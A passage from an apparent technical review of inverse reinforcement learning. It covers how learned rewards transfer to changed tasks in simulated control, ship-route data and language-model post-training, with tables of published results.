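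In his main example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 to her, even if it has no intrinsic worth. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. A utility function could record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values being healthy, but not that she values being vaccinated because it helps her stay healthy. An IRL method that assigns reward to being vaccinated would wrongly predict that she would still get the vaccine after learning she was immune.

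This is a good objection to rewards attached to whatever the demonstrator chose, like the commuter's liking for bridges. It is weaker against IRL in general, because a planner with a reward for avoiding the flu and a model of how vaccines work would make the same calculation as de Font-Reaulx's formula. He accepts that reinforcement learning already has the tools for this. The hard part is learning which values are basic. The paper contains an argument and a formula but no experiment.

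### Which mistakes spoil a forecast

Each of these objections threatens forecasts only if the true explanation and the mistaken one predict different actions in some new situation. Demonstrations from that situation could then expose the mistake. If no such situation exists, forecasts are safe, but more demonstrations won't correct the reward.

| Mistake | Forecast in new situations | Reward as a guide to value |
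|---|---|---|
| Wrong temperature | unaffected if the true temperature stays the same | wrong only in scale |
| Right reward for Alice, but no allowance for procrastination | wrong | right |
| The tall van's options, the closed café, the 99 days of work | wrong | wrong |
| Sign of both reward and planner reversed | right | reversed |
| Extra reward after a forced injection | right | wrong |

Alice's case shows that a correct reward doesn't guarantee a good forecast. An observer who knows exactly how much she wants to finish her paper, but assumes she plans rationally, will expect her to write it on the first day.

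The reversed signs are an artificial example, but Steinhardt and Evans give a realistic one with a similar structure. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed. A model in which he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of situations. But he may be addicted or in denial about the risks, and an assistant that cared about him wouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans mention proposals to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but they consider turning this into a workable and safe algorithm an open problem.

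## Simulation experiments that change the task after the reward is learned

Bob's case is hard to settle because nobody can look up what he values. In a simulation, researchers choose the true reward themselves, hide it from the IRL algorithm and later use it to check the result. Most experiments of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Train an agent on the true reward and record its behaviour as demonstrations.
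2. Infer a reward from the demonstrations.
3. Change the starting positions, the dynamics or the agent's body.
4. Train a new agent on the learned reward in the changed task, and score it with the true reward.

Another agent, trained on the true reward in the changed task, shows how high a score is achievable. If it succeeds and the agent with the learned reward fails, the failure is due to the learned reward, not the task.

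Researchers usually also test a policy from behavioural cloning or GAIL, without training it further after the change. This comparison favours the learned reward, because the agent that uses it is trained in the changed task. It is fairer to compare two agents that get the same training in the changed task but use different learned rewards.

The demonstrators are the main weakness of the design. They are usually agents trained by an optimisation algorithm, so they pursue the reward much as the IRL method assumes. The experiments can therefore test whether a method picks a good reward from the feasible set, but not whether it works on people who procrastinate or have false beliefs.

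### A high score is not an accurate forecast

The score in the last step measures how well the new agent performs, not whether it acts as the demonstrator would. After the bridge closed, an agent that always took the best road would outscore the commuter but mispredict many of the commuter's trips. Similarly, an agent that goes left around an obstacle can score as well as a demonstrator who would always go right.

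The score is the right measure for someone building a robot, but it is only indirect evidence of how well the learned reward predicts behaviour. Researchers could test this directly by training a new demonstrator on the true reward in the changed task and checking how well the learned reward predicts its actions. Few do, although Shah and colleagues ran a test of this kind with their biased demonstrators.

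### Adversarial IRL and the moved wall

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the pattern for these experiments. They split *f*, the log-probability function that basic adversarial IRL learns, into two parts:

*f*(*s*, *s*′) = *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*).

Here *g* is the reward to be kept. The terms in *h* have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in *g*. After training, only *g* is transferred to the new task.

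In the two-corridor example, the log-probabilities of turning left and right are −0.313 and −1.313. Both turns start in the hall, so (ignoring discounting) the difference of 1 can only come from *h*, which must be higher by 1 for room L than for room R. If each room has a single exit and both exits lead to the same place, the log-probability of taking the exit is zero, so in each room *g* must cancel *h*, apart from an amount that is the same for both. Therefore *g* is also higher by 1 for room L, and an agent trained on *g* will tend to turn right after the builder swaps the corridors.

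Fu and colleagues proved that *g* equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and training has reached its optimum. They also proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

The theorem also requires a condition called *decomposability*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both of them in one step from the same state. Decomposability means that chains of these links connect every pair of states.

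A chessboard shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose a piece must move one square sideways, up or down on every turn. It always lands on the opposite colour, so black squares are linked only to black squares and white only to white. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward for every black square and subtracting 1 for every white one would leave behaviour unchanged, because the next turn's −1, discounted to −0.9, cancels the 0.9. But if a new rule lets the piece stay where it is, an agent with this reward could stay on a black square and collect 0.9 every turn. Demonstrations in which the piece could already stay put would rule out the extra reward.

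The first experiment used a random environment with 16 states and a reward only in state 0. The state-only version recovered that reward up to a constant and led to optimal behaviour under new random dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than acting at random.

In the second, an agent had to get past a wall in a small maze to reach a goal. During training the way round was on the left, and afterwards it was on the right. In the third, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

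| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| New agent, true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New agent, adversarial IRL reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New agent, adversarial IRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Old GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The two adversarial IRL agents got the same practice in the changed task, so that cannot explain the gap between them. The reward on states and actions encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the maze agent nearly matched the one trained on the true reward. The ant learned to turn and crawl on its two hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, but it earned less than half the achievable score.

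Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the demonstrator scored 1,811 in the original task. Adversarial IRL scored 1,840 when its reward depended on states and actions, but only 892 when it depended on states alone. On two simpler tasks the restriction made little difference.

### Rewards that give no guidance off the path

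Moving a wall changes the dynamics. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same but the agent starts somewhere new.

Maximum-entropy IRL improves its fit by raising the reward where the demonstrations go and lowering it where the current model goes. If the reward depends on a single feature, such as travel time, each change affects every route. A neural network that takes raw coordinates can instead raise the reward only in a narrow strip along the demonstrated paths. The learned reward then fits the demonstrations well but is almost flat elsewhere, so it gives little guidance to an agent that starts away from those paths.

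BC-IRL learns the reward differently. The current policy first explores, then takes a training step to increase its reward. The algorithm compares the updated policy's actions in the demonstrated states with the demonstrator's, using the same squared error as behavioural cloning. It then works backwards through the training step to find what change to the reward would have reduced this error, and makes that change. Because the training step depends on the rewards the policy received while exploring, the algorithm also adjusts the reward in states that don't appear in any demonstration.

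Szot and colleagues first tried this with an agent that moves on a plane towards a goal in the centre. From four demonstrations, adversarial IRL learned an X-shaped reward, with high values along the four demonstrated paths, while BC-IRL learned a smooth bowl centred on the goal. New agents then trained with the learned rewards from unfamiliar starting points. Their average final error was 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward, 0.53 with adversarial IRL and 0.36 with an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the results for the other two methods varied a great deal between runs.

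With three times as much training, the adversarial IRL agent's error fell to 0.08. All four demonstrations ended at the goal, so the X-shaped reward had its peak in nearly the right place, and the agent only needed longer to find it. A low score after retraining can therefore mean that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or that it favours the right behaviour but is hard to learn from. The difference matters for forecasting because a planner that computes the best route exactly, as is possible on a small road map, would still find it when the reward is flat in most places.

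In the next task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a point in space. The goals in the 100 demonstrations lay within a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes. In the original cube, new agents succeeded 100% of the time with the BC-IRL reward and 96% with the adversarial IRL reward.

| Method | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
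| New agent, BC-IRL reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| New agent, adversarial IRL reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| Old BC-IRL policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| Old adversarial IRL policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Old GAIL policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning | 86% | 56% | 35% |

In the 40-centimetre cube, training a new agent on either reward worked much better than keeping any of the old policies. In the largest cube, which has about 21 times the volume of the original, the adversarial IRL reward was no more useful than the policy learned with it. Success in the original cube was almost no help in predicting this result.

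### Learning from several tasks

Villin and colleagues found that demonstrations from several environments can reveal more about a reward than the same number from one environment. Related tasks with different goals can also help, because an algorithm can learn what their rewards have in common and then needs less evidence to infer the next reward.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced PEMIRL, a method that learns a reward for a new task from a single demonstration. It trains on a mixture of unlabelled demonstrations from many tasks. One network turns a demonstration into a short code for its task, and the reward function takes that code as an extra input. The learned reward could still not depend on the code, so the method favours rewards whose trajectories make it possible to work out which code produced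 them. For a new task, the method infers the code from the demonstration and uses it in the reward function.

Yu and colleagues compared PEMIRL with an imitation method that used a similar code but learned no proper reward. In the original environments, the two methods performed a new task from one demonstration about equally well. In one task, an ant had to walk forwards or backwards to match the demonstration. PEMIRL's policy scored 846 and the imitation policy 872, compared with 969 for the demonstrator.

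They then repeated the maze and disabled-ant tests, changing the environment after the demonstration. In the table, "discriminator" refers to the imitation method's classifier, whose output was used as a reward.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trained on the true reward | −5.4 | 331 |
| New agent, PEMIRL reward | −9.0 | 153 |
| New agent, imitation method's discriminator | −29.7 | −39 |
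| Old PEMIRL policy | −28.9 | −47 |
| Old imitation policy | −29.4 | −51 |

The two methods thus imitated about equally well, but their rewards differed greatly in usefulness after the task changed. As in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the same algorithm, TRPO, trained both the demonstrators and the new agents, so the demonstrators were close to ideal for the method.

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, keep the goal fixed and vary the body. Simulated ants with different disabled legs move their joints differently, but their torsos travel similarly. A reward based on the torso should therefore transfer better than one based on the legs. Their method compresses the states from two source tasks into one shared description and learns a reward on it, so nobody has to choose the torso by hand.

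In the half-cheetah experiment, one source task disabled the rear leg and the other disabled the front leg, while both legs worked in the target task. I2L, the best of three rival methods, scored 4,396 and 4,519 on the source tasks, slightly better on average than Gui and Doshi's method, which scored 4,404 and 4,359. But on the target task, Gui and Doshi's method scored 5,835 and I2L scored 4,513, compared with 6,420 for an expert.

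Another test changed a simulated robot arm's task from feeding a disabled person to scratching an itch. The new agent scored −3.8, compared with −10.1 for the best rival and −1.2 for an expert. However, every method's reward in this test included a fixed bonus for reaching the itch, so the learned rewards had to guide the arm but didn't have to identify the goal.

Gui and Doshi also prove a theorem about when a reward transfers. It requires experts in the source and target tasks to pass through similar compressed states, and the agent in the source task to closely match the expert in that task. But the theorem defines a transferable reward by what the agent does in the source task, and doesn't cover an agent that trains on the reward in the target task. A reward that reproduces the old behaviour but fails under new dynamics could still meet this definition, so the experiments are better evidence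 for the method.

*ConTraIRL* (2026) separates what it learns about the body from what it learns about the goal. If the demonstrations show a healthy ant walking backwards and a disabled ant walking forwards, the method can build a reward for a disabled ant walking backwards by combining what it learned about disabled ants with what it learned about walking backwards. The demonstrations must include both the body and the goal, but need not show them together.

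### When demonstrations are scarce

Robots that open doors or stack blocks face new arrangements every time, and a few demonstrations can't cover them all. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, assume that the researcher has a few demonstrations of the task itself, many of related tasks, and a simulator where the robot can practise. Their reward has two parts:

reward = *d*(*s*, *a*) + λ(*p*(*s*) − *p*(*s*′)).

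The first part, *d*, comes from a classifier that uses one demonstration to predict whether a state and action could come from an expert at the same task. Training on all the tasks lets it learn what expert behaviour looks like across different arrangements. The second part uses *p*, an estimate of how many time steps a state is from the nearest expert state, and rewards the agent for moving closer.

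The second part, after discounting, is potential shaping. Fu and colleagues discard their shaping term because it can mislead an agent under new dynamics. Liu and Zhang add one because it gives the agent a direction to follow when it has strayed from the demonstrations, where the X-shaped reward was flat. These choices are compatible because Liu and Zhang's agent practises in the same environment where the shaping term is learned.

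Across nine tasks, their method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. The best rival, a form of behavioural cloning that also trained on the related tasks, averaged 40.7%. GAIL averaged 35.9%, adversarial IRL 26.1% and PEMIRL 11.0%. Liu and Zhang suggest that PEMIRL did badly because it needs a lot of training across many tasks and the amount of training was fixed. They conclude that inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly when there are few demonstrations and much variation.

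With 200 demonstrations, Liu and Zhang's method succeeded 85% of the time on five tasks, while three simpler methods averaged 70%. Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage with that many demonstrations, since they cover most of what the robot will encounter.

These results are weaker evidence for transfer than they might seem. The reward keeps changing while the agent practises in the target task, so nobody has tested whether the finished reward would work on its own. One competing method froze its reward before practice began and averaged 14.6%, a score Liu and Zhang attribute to the agent exploiting flaws in the reward.

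### Three tests that rank the same rewards differently

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, measured prediction and retraining in the same experiment, with real demonstrators. They mapped 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic onto hexagonal cells about 7 kilometres wide. At each step, a simulated ship can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. Its state includes the ice, wind and waves, the ship's characteristics and the position of its destination.

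Nobody knows the true reward of a real crew, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues instead measured how much probability each method gave to the actual moves of ships that were not in the training data. They also measured how often an agent trained from scratch on the learned reward reached its destination. The first column of figures below gives their average log-likelihoods converted into a typical probability for each actual move.

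| Method | Probability of the actual move | New agent reaches destination |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 15% | 9% |
| Maximum-causal-entropy IRL, linear reward | 17% | 18% |
| PEMIRL, matched to adversarial IRL | 20% | 59% |
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states and actions | 23% | 59% |
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states only | 24% | 81% |
| GAIL | 25% | 62% |
| PEMIRL, original software | 28% | 35% |
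| Behavioural cloning | 28% | no reward to train on |
| Network with memory of the voyage so far | 44% | no reward to train on |

The best predictor, by a wide margin, was a method that learned only a policy. Among the methods that learned a reward, the original PEMIRL software predicted moves best, but training on its reward gave success rates that varied widely between runs. As in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the state-only reward was the most useful for training a new agent, even though it was only slightly better at prediction than the version with actions.

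PEMIRL's code for each ship made predictions worse than those of the matched version of adversarial IRL and left the success rate unchanged. Ships behaved differently mostly because they sailed different routes through different ice, and the reward already included that information.

GAIL's result is surprising because a perfectly trained discriminator is useless as a reward. GAIL's discriminator evidently still contained some information about where ships go, unlike the one Yu and colleagues tried.

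The third test compared whole routes, and the ranking of the methods reversed again. Routes planned with the linear reward followed the right corridor, typically straying no more than about 46 kilometres from the real ones, although they failed to stop at the destination. Routes from the matched versions of PEMIRL and adversarial IRL were 12 to 14 times too long. Small errors at each step barely affect the probability of the next move, but they can add up to a very poor voyage.

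Yet the linear reward was the worst for training a new agent. The agent's success rate rose to 38.5% and then fell to 17.5%, as it learned to loiter in areas of high reward instead of finishing the voyage. The softmax planner used to fit the reward had drawn the realistic routes, with a limited number of steps. The new agent instead learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as it could. Both used the same reward and map, so the different outcomes came from the model of behaviour.

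## Language models trained on demonstrations with and without a learned reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, treat this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics simply add that token to the end, so they are deterministic and fully known. The reward is missing because nobody has a formula for a helpful or harmless answer.

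Developers often have example answers, though, from human experts or a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make each token of an example more probable, given the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning, and it produces a generative model of answers without a reward function. IRL methods learn a reward function from the same examples, then train the language model to score well on it or use it to pick the highest-scoring of several answers.

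*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual argument for learning the reward, that the model can then depart from the examples in ways that still serve the intent behind them. Another argument is that mistakes build up. Fine-tuning trains the model only on text that the demonstrators wrote, but in use the model continues its own text, so one odd sentence can lead to others. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite a 2011 proof that in the worst case the number of errors grows with the square of the answer's length.

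Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this second argument applies to language models as it does to robots. A robot can steer back on course, but a language model normally can't delete what it has written, so it is less clear what it would learn from practice.

### Covering every answer or avoiding rare ones

Sun and van der Schaar describe both routes as ways of bringing the model's distribution of answers, *q*, close to the demonstrator's, *p*. The routes differ in how they measure closeness:

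- forward divergence: Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)
- reverse divergence: Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*)

The forward version averages over the demonstrator's answers, so it is large if the model almost never gives an answer that the demonstrator gives often. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the examples, which is equivalent to minimising the forward version. The reverse version averages over the model's own answers, so it is large if the model often writes things the demonstrator would rarely write, but leaving out one of the demonstrator's answers increases it only slightly.

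Suppose support staff respond to a complaint by offering a refund 49% of the time, a replacement 49% of the time, and a muddled combination of both 2% of the time. Neither of the two available models can copy the staff exactly.

| | Refund | Replacement | Muddled offer | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Model A | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
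| Model B | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Model A, which covers both common answers but is muddled a third of the time, has the lower forward divergence. Model B has the lower reverse divergence. It nearly always gives a sensible answer but almost never offers a replacement. Model B would make the better chatbot, but it would be worse at predicting what the staff will do. If a model could copy the staff exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

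### A reward built from example answers

Reverse divergence is harder to minimise because it requires the demonstrator's probability for whatever the model writes, which the examples don't include. The solution is to use the discriminator from adversarial IRL, a classifier whose log-odds serve as the reward. If the classifier is perfect, its log-odds equal log *p* − log *q*, where *p* is the demonstrator's probability and *q* is the model's.

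Retraining the classifier every time the model changes takes a lot of compute and is unstable, so Sun and van der Schaar train it only once. If the examples come from GPT-4 and the model is much smaller, a classifier can separate their answers by formatting or by the verbs GPT-4 tends to use, and rewarding those features would not improve the answers. Sun and van der Schaar therefore fine-tune the small model on the examples first, then have the classifier compare its answers with those it gave before fine-tuning, which share most of the same quirks.

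The approach, called Alignment from Demonstrations, was tested on two sets of prompts, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. The harmlessness test used GPT-2 and about 25,600 example answers from GPT-4. The helpfulness test used a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters and about 42,700 example answers, also from GPT-4.

Fine-tuning alone did well on harmlessness, where it scored higher than GPT-4's own answers according to publicly available reward models. It fell short of GPT-4 on helpfulness, where good answers vary more. Sun and van der Schaar then had the fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and used the learned reward to pick one. GPT-4 judged the results:

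| Comparison | Harmlessness (win / tie / loss) | Helpfulness (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's pick against the fine-tuned model | 68 / 15 / 18% | 93 / 4 / 3% |
| Learned reward's pick against the pick of a reward trained on preferences | 42 / 35 / 23% | 32 / 30 / 38% |

The result in the second row is more impressive because the learned reward had only examples, while the rival reward had annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers. The first row's test was less even, because one side could choose from several attempts. GPT-4 also wrote the examples, so as the judge it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

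The result is rather surprising given how this reward is constructed. A perfect classifier's log-odds would equal log *q*<sub>after</sub> − log *q*<sub>before</sub>, the change that fine-tuning made to the log-probability of the answer. Anyone with both models could calculate that change without training a classifier, so in the ideal case the reward is just another way of writing the fitted model.

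The reward can still change behaviour a great deal. Suppose the original model refuses a dubious request 20% of the time, the demonstrator refuses 60% of the time, and fine-tuning matches the demonstrator perfectly. The reward is then ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 for refusing and ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 for complying. Picking the highest-reward answer out of four from the fine-tuned model gives a refusal whenever at least one of the four is a refusal, which happens 97% of the time. A judge of harmlessness would probably prefer this behaviour, but the reward has pushed the refusal rate further in the direction of fine-tuning, well past the demonstrator's 60%.

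### Why a reward should add nothing in principle

Swamy and colleagues start from the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about the source than the dataset does. The reward is learned from the dataset, and the answers that the model later writes and scores come from the model and the reward. Neither step adds evidence about what people want, so fitting the model directly to the data ought to work at least as well as learning a reward first.

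Most of their paper concerns preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers, but they argue that the same reasoning covers example answers. They compare fitting a policy directly to the preferences with fitting a reward first and then training a policy on it. They prove that both routes end at the same policy if the rewards and the policies can represent exactly the same set of functions and the optimisation is exact. This is because softmax planning with log π as the reward returns π, which is also why the commuter's log-frequency reward led back to the lookup table.

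SPIN, a 2024 method for training language models on demonstrations, raises the probability of the demonstrated answers and lowers that of the model's own answers. In a simplified version of SPIN, lowering the probability of the model's own answers has no effect on average, so the method reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If π is the probability the model gives an answer, the average gradient of log π over the model's own answers is Σ π ∇log π = ∇ Σ π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

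In practice, learning a reward model first worked better than training directly on human choices. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. They compared two methods with the same starting model, data and optimiser. The direct method fitted the policy to the human choices. The other method trained a reward model on those choices, used it to rank 25 new summaries for each post, and trained the policy on the best and worst of the 25. The second method's summaries were better, as judged by GPT-4o. A policy already trained on the human choices also improved with further training on the reward model's rankings, with no new human data.

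### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues examine several explanations for this gap. One is that the extra summaries make optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of posts the policy trained on barely helped. Another is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text. They did, but they were also better on familiar text, which needs explaining too.

The hypothesis they find most convincing is that a model that judges answers can often be simpler than one that writes them. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every cell. There may therefore be enough examples to learn the judging model but too few to learn the writing model directly. Reinforcement learning then trains the writing model to score well with the judging model, which takes computation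 but no more data. It has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas training directly on the examples searches all policies.

This is close to Ng and Russell's original argument for IRL, that the reward is the most succinct description of a task, but they assumed a small set of possible rewards. In language models the reward model is usually as large as the policy, so in principle it is just as hard to learn. Swamy and colleagues reply that large neural networks tend to find simple functions first and need less data when the right function is simple.

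They found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as larger reward models, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They then tried to eliminate the gap in two ways. The first was to ask for two-word summaries, which are about as simple to write as to judge. Training on the reward model's rankings then improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

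The second was to make judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric based on how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference for every post, and anyone who knew the references could copy them out. The learned reward gave no improvement either, although more direct training still helped slightly, so the scores hadn't reached their ceiling.

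Both results are good evidence for the hypothesis, which predicted them, but they aren't conclusive. Two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement of any kind. The hypothesis implies that the gap should vanish with enough data, but in Swamy and colleagues' experiments it stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the dataset grew. They think even the full dataset was far too small to determine the best policy.

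### Learning to reason from answers alone

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) compared training on example answers with and without a learned reward, on three tasks that differ in how hard an answer is to check. In Countdown, the model combines four whole numbers to make 24, and a solution is much easier to check than to find. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. The third task was writing poems.

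Their method, RARO, trains one language model as both a policy and a critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic is given the policy's answer and the expert's, and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for picking correctly, and the policy is rewarded when the critic mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's. The table gives the share of correct answers or, for poems, the share that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's poem. The last column is for a model trained with a program that checks answers.

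| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Trained with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

With the smaller model, the learned reward added 13.7 points on Countdown and 5.6 on DeepMath, as the hypothesis about judges would suggest. But with the larger model, the gain on DeepMath rose to 15.2 points, even though checking an answer there was supposed to be as hard as solving the problem. One reason may be that the critic doesn't have to check from scratch, because it is given the expert's answer, unlabelled, and can compare the two answers without solving the problem.

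Supervised fine-tuning and RARO also differ in more than the reward. The examples contain answers without the reasoning behind them, so supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer straight away, while RARO lets it reason first. To fit a reasoning model directly, Cai and colleagues would have to add up the probability of an answer over every possible chain of reasoning, which is impractical. They derive their reward to avoid that sum, while still aiming to approximately maximise the likelihood of the expert's answers. The reward is then a tool for fitting a generative model whose latent variable is the reasoning.

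On Countdown, the trained model learned to try a combination and, when the result was too high, go back and try another, although the examples never showed this kind of search. Fine-tuning on answers didn't produce it. This partly answers Swamy and colleagues' doubt about practice, because a model that can't delete a mistake can still write a correction after it. When the reasoning limit was raised to 4,096 tokens, twice the limit in training, RARO's accuracy on Countdown rose to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model's stayed at 40.7%.

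### Using the reward on another task

These tests all used new questions of the same kind as the training questions. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also applied rewards learned on one subject to another. They used demonstrations with full reasoning for school arithmetic, medical questions and a mixed set of mostly scientific questions. Their critic scores the reasoning token by token. To stop it from merely detecting the expert's style, they counted the model's own reasoning as good whenever it reached the expert's answer, and added expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples.

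The reward gave mixed results as a training signal. It beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, but only after Fanconi and colleagues picked the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. On arithmetic, one model reached 70.1% with fine-tuning, 85.8% with a reward based on the critic's score for the last token, and 38.4% with a reward for every token. The researchers attribute the failure to the critic's errors on individual tokens, which made the reward noisy.

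The reward was more reliable for choosing among finished answers. Reward models trained on each subject, built on two different language models, were used to pick the best of 16 answers that a third language model had written on each subject. All 18 pairings of reward model and subject beat a random pick. In 12 of them, the reward model had been trained on a different subject, and these pairings had gains of up to 13 percentage points.

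This is the clearest evidence here that a reward learned from text demonstrations can work on a new kind of task. But it only covers ranking, since no model was trained on a reward learned from another subject. The critics were also language models with billions of parameters, which may already have contained a good deal of information about arithmetic and medicine. Comparing them with the same critics before they were trained on any demonstrations would show how much of the gain came from the learned reward.

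*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a step towards agents by training a language model to use tools as well as write text. The model answers arithmetic questions through chains of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "power", and its training data come from several demonstrators, none of them necessarily optimal. We can't learn much from such short chains about long tasks, where Swamy and colleagues expect a learned reward to help most.

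### Recovering what a model was trained to do

IRL can also use an already trained language model as its demonstrator. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they knew the true reward function. They then tried to recover it from the models' outputs by learning to score non-toxic text from the fine-tuned model above toxic text from the original.

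The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the original classifier. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to train new models. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward, compared with 6.7% with the original. For the larger model, it fell only from 23.7% to about 22% with either reward.

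High accuracy still left the reward ambiguous. The smaller model's run produced 60 reward functions, one after each round of training. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some gave large penalties for toxic sentences and others gave large bonuses for harmless ones. Classification depends only on whether a sentence's reward is above or below a threshold, but the behaviour of a model trained on the reward also depends on how far above or below it is.

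Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as useful because a developer can pick the reward that suits the task. It is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what a model's developers actually rewarded. The researchers also already knew to contrast toxic text with non-toxic text, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown goal would have to guess which contrast to draw.

### When the reward differs from the fitted model

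Developers usually train a language model to raise its reward while staying close to a reference model. The best policy under that objective is

π(*y*) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where β sets how strongly the reference holds the policy back. Any fitted model is therefore the best policy for the reward β log(π<sub>fit</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), which only re-expresses it.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *rePIRL* that an explicit reward is still useful in practice because developers can combine it with other rewards. If an expert's reasoning is sound but long-winded, they could add a penalty for length and train a model that reasons just as well in fewer words, which would be a real case of planning again after the reward has changed.

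But if the reward is only the fitted model in another form, the formula gives π<sub>fit</sub> exp(−penalty/β), which no longer contains the learned reward. Suppose the fitted model writes a long proof 60% of the time and a short one 40%, and the penalty for the long one equals β. The new model writes the long proof 36% of the time, the same as if a developer had trained the fitted model on the penalty alone.

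A learned reward can therefore improve on the fitted model only where the two disagree and the reward is right. Wu and colleagues suggest using the reward on questions that neither the expert nor the trained model handles well, where such disagreements would be most valuable. Fanconi and colleagues provide some evidence that these disagreements occur. When there were only a few candidate answers, picking by the learned reward worked better than picking by the fine-tuned model's log-probability. With more candidates, a majority vote weighted by the reward worked best.

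Most of these experiments measure whether answers are correct or whether a judge likes them. Like the scores in simulated control, these measures are only indirect evidence of how well a model predicts what demonstrators will do. To test this directly, researchers would need to train models with and without a learned reward, give them a kind of task that the demonstrations did not cover, and compare the probabilities the models assign to the answers the demonstrators then write.

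## Forecasts of recorded human and animal behaviour

Researchers who record drivers, seabirds and mice can compare a model's predictions directly with what the demonstrators did next, which most of the language-model studies do not do. They usually test the model on held-out behaviour from the same environment, which measures fit. Testing transfer requires behaviour recorded after a change, such as a new railway line or subsidy, and the best examples come from economics. Good results on held-out behaviour are weak evidence of transfer. In the commuter example, two rewards fit the behaviour equally well but led to different predictions once the bridge closed.

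### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

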